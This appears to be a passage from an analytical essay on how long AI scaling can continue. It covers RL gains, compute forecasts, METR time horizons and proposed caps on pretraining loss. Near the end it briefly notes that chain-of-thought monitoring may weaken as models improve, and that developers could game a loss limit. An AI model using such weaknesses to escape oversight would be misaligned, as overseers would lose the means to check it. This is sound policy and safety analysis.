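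Newer evidence is mixed. Later in 2025, researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer on a wider variety of problems, and it solved some that its base model had failed in every attempt. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* explains the scaling curves as the result of a model choosing between strategies. In a simple version, a model has a good strategy and a bad one, and RL makes the odds of choosing the good one grow as C^B. The share of attempts that use the good strategy is then 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B), which is the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted. So RL could produce that curve without teaching the model anything new, but the curve doesn't prove this, because learning new skills could also slow down near a ceiling.

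On long tasks, the distinction between making a model more reliable and giving it new abilities starts to lose its meaning. A base model that takes the right step 10% of the time would complete ten steps in a row about once in ten billion attempts, so nobody would ever see it finish the task, even though it can take each step. If RL raised the rate to 90%, the model would finish 35% of the time.

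The WeirdML result also fits poorly with the idea that RL unlocks one general ability, which should have helped there too. More likely, RL gives large gains on the kinds of problems developers train for and smaller gains elsewhere. The base model still matters a great deal, as the sixfold reduction in RL compute shows, so a long stall in pretraining would probably make RL less productive.

### How fast do models improve at a fixed loss?

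In November 2026 Ivanov estimated how much of recent progress would remain if loss stopped falling. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted their public ECI scores with a linear function of the finished model's release date and the base model's loss, adjusted for differences in tokenizers. Together, these two variables explained 90% of the variation in scores.

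At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% (interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open reasoning models over the same period. Measuring loss on different text changed this share little. Using models from only one laboratory changed it more, but the wider interval still included 52%.

The closed models in the table above improved faster at constant loss. The Sonnet models gained 10 points in eight months, a rate of 15 a year, and OpenAI's models gained 22 points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3. Those scores are on Anthropic's scale, and the OpenAI comparison includes the one-time jump from ordinary models to reasoning models. All of Ivanov's models could already reason, so his figure is a better guide to steady progress. But Ivanov is unsure whether his result applies to leading closed developers, which have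 far more compute for RL than most open ones.

The release date in his fit also captures everything else that improves with time, including training on questions that resemble the benchmarks. Developers of open models can also train them on answers from stronger closed models. Some of the gain at a fixed loss might therefore come from better pretraining at another company, and that part would stop if pretraining slowed everywhere.

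Ivanov concludes that, if his result carries over, the proposed cap on loss would cut the pace of progress by about half at most. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because a cap would change what developers do. Researchers who now work on pretraining would move to RL and longer reasoning, which could speed up progress there. But they would be applying those methods year after year to base models that no longer improved, which could slow progress.

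## How many more years do experts expect scaling to continue?

Most forecasters who give a date expect training compute to keep growing at its current rate until some time between 2027 and 2031. Few expect growth to stop then. They disagree mainly about how much it will slow, and whether AI systems will by then do enough research to make up for the slowdown. Many of them also rely on the same estimates from Epoch AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had gathered separate data.

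### Forecasts with dates

One of the best-known forecasts is *Situational Awareness* (2024), in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extrapolates the size of training clusters to 2030. The *Compute Forecast* for the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario (2025) starts from the supply of chips. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov asks how long investors can keep paying for larger clusters. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives his view in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) builds on Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, and Epoch AI has since published *AI in 2030*, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

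| Forecaster and date | What is meant to continue | Until when | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Training compute growing about threefold a year | About 2030 | Spending can't keep rising this fast after a trillion-dollar cluster |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | The largest runs growing four- to fivefold a year | At least 2030 | Power, chips, data and money all look sufficient |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | A developer's total compute growing 2.2-fold a year | Slowing soon, with a trillion-dollar cluster in 2035 instead of 2030 | Larger projects take longer to build |
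| Nesov, 2025 | Training compute growing 3.55-fold a year | 2027 to 2029 | Funding can't keep rising without a huge commercial success |
| Patel, 2025 | Training compute growing more than fourfold a year | 2030 at the latest | Chips, power and the share of GDP |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025 | A further 10,000-fold increase in training compute | Well within a decade | Power and other limits |
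| AI 2027, 2025 | The world's AI compute growing 2.25-fold a year | December 2027, where the forecast ends | Chip supply |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Leading developers' compute growing about fourfold a year | A few more years | Developers will run out of other companies' capacity to take over |

Experts often cite 2030, but not always for the same reason. Epoch AI chose it as the end of its study and found that growth could last that long. Patel says growth can't continue past 2030. He was more pessimistic in Limitless' *Dwarkesh Patel*, a podcast interview, where he expected energy and advanced chip factories to run short by 2028, or 2030 at the latest. At the 4.5-fold yearly growth that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes, a 10,000-fold increase would take about six years, until 2031.

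Epoch AI's two forecasts from 2025 also seem to conflict because one covers a developer's total compute and the other covers its largest training run. Long construction times slow the growth of total compute first. Epoch AI thought a developer could still grow its largest run fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving it a larger share of the total.

### How slow would growth become?

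Nesov, who gives the most explicit forecast, compares the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones planned for OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Computing power would grow 160-fold over those four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Better chips account for only about 1.4-fold a year, and the rest comes from higher spending.

The Abilene system was expected to cost $22 billion to $28 billion. At the same rate of growth in spending, its successor in 2028 would cost $140 billion and the one in 2030 would cost $770 billion. Nesov considers the 2028 system borderline plausible, but thinks the 2030 system probably can't happen unless AI becomes far more capable. Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as chips improve. Training compute might rise about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase would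 take 22 more years at a growth rate of 1.4-fold a year.

Commenters on Nesov's post disputed the figure of 1.4-fold annual growth. One counted chips instead of dollars and expected production to grow 1.3-fold a year and performance 1.2-fold. Together these give 1.56-fold annual growth, which shortens the 22 years to 17. Chipmakers might also cut their large profit margins. Nesov replied that even a 60% saving on the whole system would equal less than three years of growth, and that an early saving would make the later slowdown look sharper.

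Another commenter expected a delay between a slowdown in compute growth and a noticeable slowdown in progress, because developers need time to learn how to use larger clusters and can keep finding better methods on the hardware they already have. If compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress might not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

The doubt about funding is the part of Nesov's argument that has held up least well. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that compute costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, while Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. A developer with margins like that can pay for larger training runs out of its own profits.

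The next limit, the world's total supply of AI compute, is harder to remove with money. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which two leading developers hold 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the world total. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. The AI Corner reports a faster scenario, in which power at the two leading laboratories triples every year while the world's doubles, so a 20% share at the start of 2026 would reach about two thirds by the end of 2028.

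After that, leading developers' compute could grow only as fast as the industry's. To keep it growing fourfold a year, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. It doesn't expect compute to stop growing, though, because even constant spending adds new and better chips every year.

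### What laboratory leaders and sceptics expect

Leaders of AI companies rarely say when scaling will end, so their spending plans are often more informative. Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the company's internal forecasts show its data centres growing from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 10 in 2027. But OpenAI's forecast of its spending to 2030, which The Information reported in 2025, implies that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. OpenAI has an incentive to show investors an ambitious plan, so this forecast is fairly good evidence that it expected growth to slow.

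Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for developers to coordinate on slowing frontier AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* mentions that call and says that its figures for AI-led research, oversight and compute would probably change if developers did coordinate. Neither Amodei's position nor Pachocki's, discussed below, suggests that they expect scaling to run out soon, because there would be little reason to negotiate limits on something about to stop by itself.

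Dwarkesh Patel expects the compute boom to end before AI can improve on the job as a human employee does, an ability he considers essential. In June 2025, he gave even odds that AI would manage this by 2032. He thinks progress after 2030 will have to come mostly from algorithms, where the easy discoveries will already be gone, so the yearly chance of reaching human-level AI will fall sharply. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called himself moderately bearish about the short term and explosively bullish about the long term.

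Sceptics mostly question where scaling leads rather than how long it can continue. Sara Hooker and the other AI100 panelists think larger models are no longer the best way to spend money. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence however large they get. One of his reasons does affect how long scaling can continue. According to a commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, LeCun's point is that predicting the next frame of a video is far harder than predicting a token, so the method that works for text may not work for video. If that is right, video will do little to relieve a shortage of text around 2030.

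### What surveys have asked

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the survey that people cite most often in this debate. It had 475 respondents, most of them academics, and 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The survey did not ask about dates.

A respondent could give that answer and still expect loss to keep falling until 2040. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. In early 2025, a respondent might have said yes or no depending on whether they saw reinforcement learning for reasoning as more scaling or as a new idea. For this purpose, it would be better to ask when the largest training run will stop growing at least threefold a year, and to ask separately what would cause the slowdown.

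### How earlier predictions turned out

People have been predicting the end of scaling since before ChatGPT. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, a year before the release of GPT-4. Around the same time, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, expected growth in computing power to slow and researchers to have to shift partly towards other approaches. Growth did slow from the rate OpenAI had calculated in 2018, when the compute used for the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year. But compute continued to grow four- to fivefold a year, and using more of it remained the industry's main strategy. Villalobos and colleagues' forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024 was also premature.

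The predictions made in late 2024 were better informed. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, wrote that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and warned that new laws relied too heavily on it. He was right that companies were turning to reasoning instead, and OpenAI's loss did stay nearly flat for another year before it began to fall quickly. But Epoch AI later found that the best score on its capability index had been growing 90% faster since April 2024, months before most people started to worry about a plateau.

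Forecasts that simply extended a trend have mostly been accurate so far. Aschenbrenner expected the largest cluster of 2026 to have about a million H100-equivalents and use about a gigawatt, and this year's largest sites are very close to both figures. AI 2027 expected the world's AI compute to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. Its stated growth rate implies about 18 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold 20 million by then, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Spending by the big cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as on track with its earlier projection.

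Developers' use of the hardware has been harder to predict. Nesov calculated that the Abilene site could train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026. The largest known run of that year, for GPT-6 Astra, used less than a quarter of that by Epoch AI's estimate, and most Claude models used less than a fortieth.

These are only the best-known predictions, so they don't amount to a proper track record. They still give some reason to trust forecasts of chips and power more than claims that a single shortage will end progress. But a good record from 2022 to 2026 is weaker evidence about 2030, because scaling has not yet required most of the world's AI chips or a noticeable share of its GDP.

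### How much would a compute slowdown delay capability?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a forecast of compute to forecast AI capability. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of human work, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

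In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and better algorithms come from experiments that also need compute. After a short adjustment period,

growth of time horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)

where growth means the yearly change in the natural logarithm. The constant ε measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute, and r how strongly algorithms respond to experiments. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon grows in proportion to that rate. Halving compute growth, from fourfold to twofold a year for example, would make the time horizon double every 14 months instead of every seven.

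Whitfill and colleagues checked whether ε is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training methods barely changed. On logarithmic axes, time horizon rose with compute along roughly straight lines over four orders of magnitude. The slopes were similar, about 0.45, so ten times the compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, but less so after the researchers corrected for the largest Llama models having been trained on too little text.

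Under the OpenAI spending forecast that slows from 2028, they project that one-month tasks at 50% reliability will arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If the flattening in their data is real, the delays are longer. Week-long tasks at 50% reliability, for example, would arrive seven years late instead of two.

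These delays are probably too long as a central forecast. The model assumes that time horizons had grown at a constant rate, which no longer looks true. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on a later METR update, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models from 2024 onwards. Compute growth did not double in that period, so something else must have contributed, most likely reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

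The starting rate matters a lot. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, takes 7.4 doublings.

| Doubling time before the slowdown | Years needed at that rate | Years needed if growth halves | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4.3 | 8.6 | 4.3 years |
| 3.5 months | 2.2 | 4.3 | 2.2 years |

The other major assumption is that extra research labour does not speed up algorithmic progress at all. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out acceleration driven by software alone. In an appendix, they relax this assumption by adding human staff, which had grown 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI. Halving compute growth then slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

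AI systems doing research could change the answer much more than human researchers could. If they made the effective research workforce grow tenfold a year, then with the constants from that appendix, the time horizon would grow slightly faster with compute doubling every year than it did with compute growing fourfold a year and only human staff. However, that formula lets labour replace compute quite freely, and ten times as many researchers might have to share the same chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection and concludes that there is a good chance compute would not prevent a software-driven acceleration. METR's later findings at Anthropic lend this some support.

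### Ending scaling on purpose

Developers could also agree to stop scaling before any of these limits applies. Pachocki proposes limits that would each stay in place until developers reached a specific safety milestone, such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects this monitoring to work less well as models improve. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Sam Altman called Pachocki's article the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and linked it to a safety-standards agreement that AI companies had made at the White House.

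Developers can't get around a limit on loss with better algorithms, which gives it one clear advantage over a limit on compute. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, would not have stopped most of the Claude models released in 2026.

Choosing a loss limit is difficult. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Measuring loss per byte on a shared test set would fix that, and Larsen and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, think a third party could easily build such a test set. A deeper problem is that nobody has been able to predict which capabilities appear at which loss. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, and he says he doesn't know what capabilities models will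 have in that range.

Kaplan supports shared measures but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Loss leaves out much of what makes models capable, developers could easily game it, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The first drawback is hard to dispute, since capabilities rose from GPT-4o to o3 while loss stayed almost constant. Ivanov estimates from open models that such a limit would at most halve the pace of progress.

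Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of gaming, in which a model never outputs the letter Z. Because the model gives Z a probability of zero, its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might find it harder to judge a company that switched to a different training objective or added data that happened to make its loss worse. Larsen and colleagues would want auditors to read the training code and data, and possibly to retrain a model briefly to see what it could really do.

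They worry more about what happens when a limit ends. Researchers would keep finding better training methods that they weren't allowed to use at full scale. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a two-year limit would leave a ninefold gain unused. With a scaling exponent of one sixth, a developer that broke the limit could then cut its reducible loss by about 31% in one step. OpenAI's sudden improvement in 2026 may have been an accidental version of this, if gw is right that it came from a two-year backlog.

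Larsen and colleagues therefore want limits on algorithmic research too. They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could build smarter systems despite a cap. They still favour Pachocki's proposal because even a temporary delay gives people time to prepare, and that benefit would not necessarily be lost if AI progress caught up quickly afterwards.
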